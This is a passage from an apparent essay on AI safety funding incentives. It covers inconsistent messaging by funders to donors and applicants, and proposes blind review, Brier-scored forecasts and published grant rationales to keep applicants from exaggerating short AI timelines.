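Organisations have the opposite incentive when they talk to donors. An anonymous commenter on the same post complained that AI safety groups advertise a shortage of people, turn applicants away because too many applied, and then say they would have taken more if they had the funding. Coefficient itself has told different audiences different things. Its appeal to other donors, as summarised in Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, describes the field as critically underfunded, while Muehlhauser told potential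 applicants that dozens of philanthropists hoped to give tens of billions.

Both statements can be true. A field can have too little money for the size of the problem and still be unable to spend next year's budget well, and groups that already depend on Coefficient may need other donors. But a donor who hears only about the shortage of money, or an applicant who hears only about the shortage of people, will be misled. An organisation could avoid this by telling donors and applicants how many suitable candidates it turned away for lack of money and how many funded jobs it couldn't fill.

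### Reducing the pressure

Funders could start by judging a project's quality separately from the applicant's timelines. They could ask every applicant whether the work would still be worth doing if transformative AI arrived in 2028, 2035 or 2045, and have one reviewer score the proposal without seeing which date the applicant expects. A project that only makes sense for 2028 might still deserve a grant, but the applicant would gain less from sounding alarmed.

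Funders could also reward accurate forecasts. Suppose a funder asks applicants for the chance that AI will pass a certain test within a year, then scores them by the squared difference between their answer and the result (1 if AI passes, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. Someone who believes the chance is 30% can expect a score of 0.21 for saying so and 0.37 for claiming 70%. If the funder uses these scores when it renews grants, applicants have a reason not to exaggerate. However, someone who is good at predicting next year's benchmarks may still be wrong about AGI.

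Forecasters could present their uncertainty more prominently. Several newspapers treated *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, as a confident prediction for 2027. Kokotajlo's median was then 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The AI Futures Project objected to the coverage but accepted that it hadn't made its medians very prominent. Its November 2026 update is subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which sounds much more certain than the probabilities in the update.

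Finally, funders could publish the reasons for their larger grants, including the timelines they assumed and whether they would have made the same grant with ten more years to spend the money. Outsiders could then check whether applicants with short timelines get funded more easily than others with similar records. This needn't take much extra work at Coefficient, where grantmakers already argue for each grant in writing, although they would have to remove confidential information.
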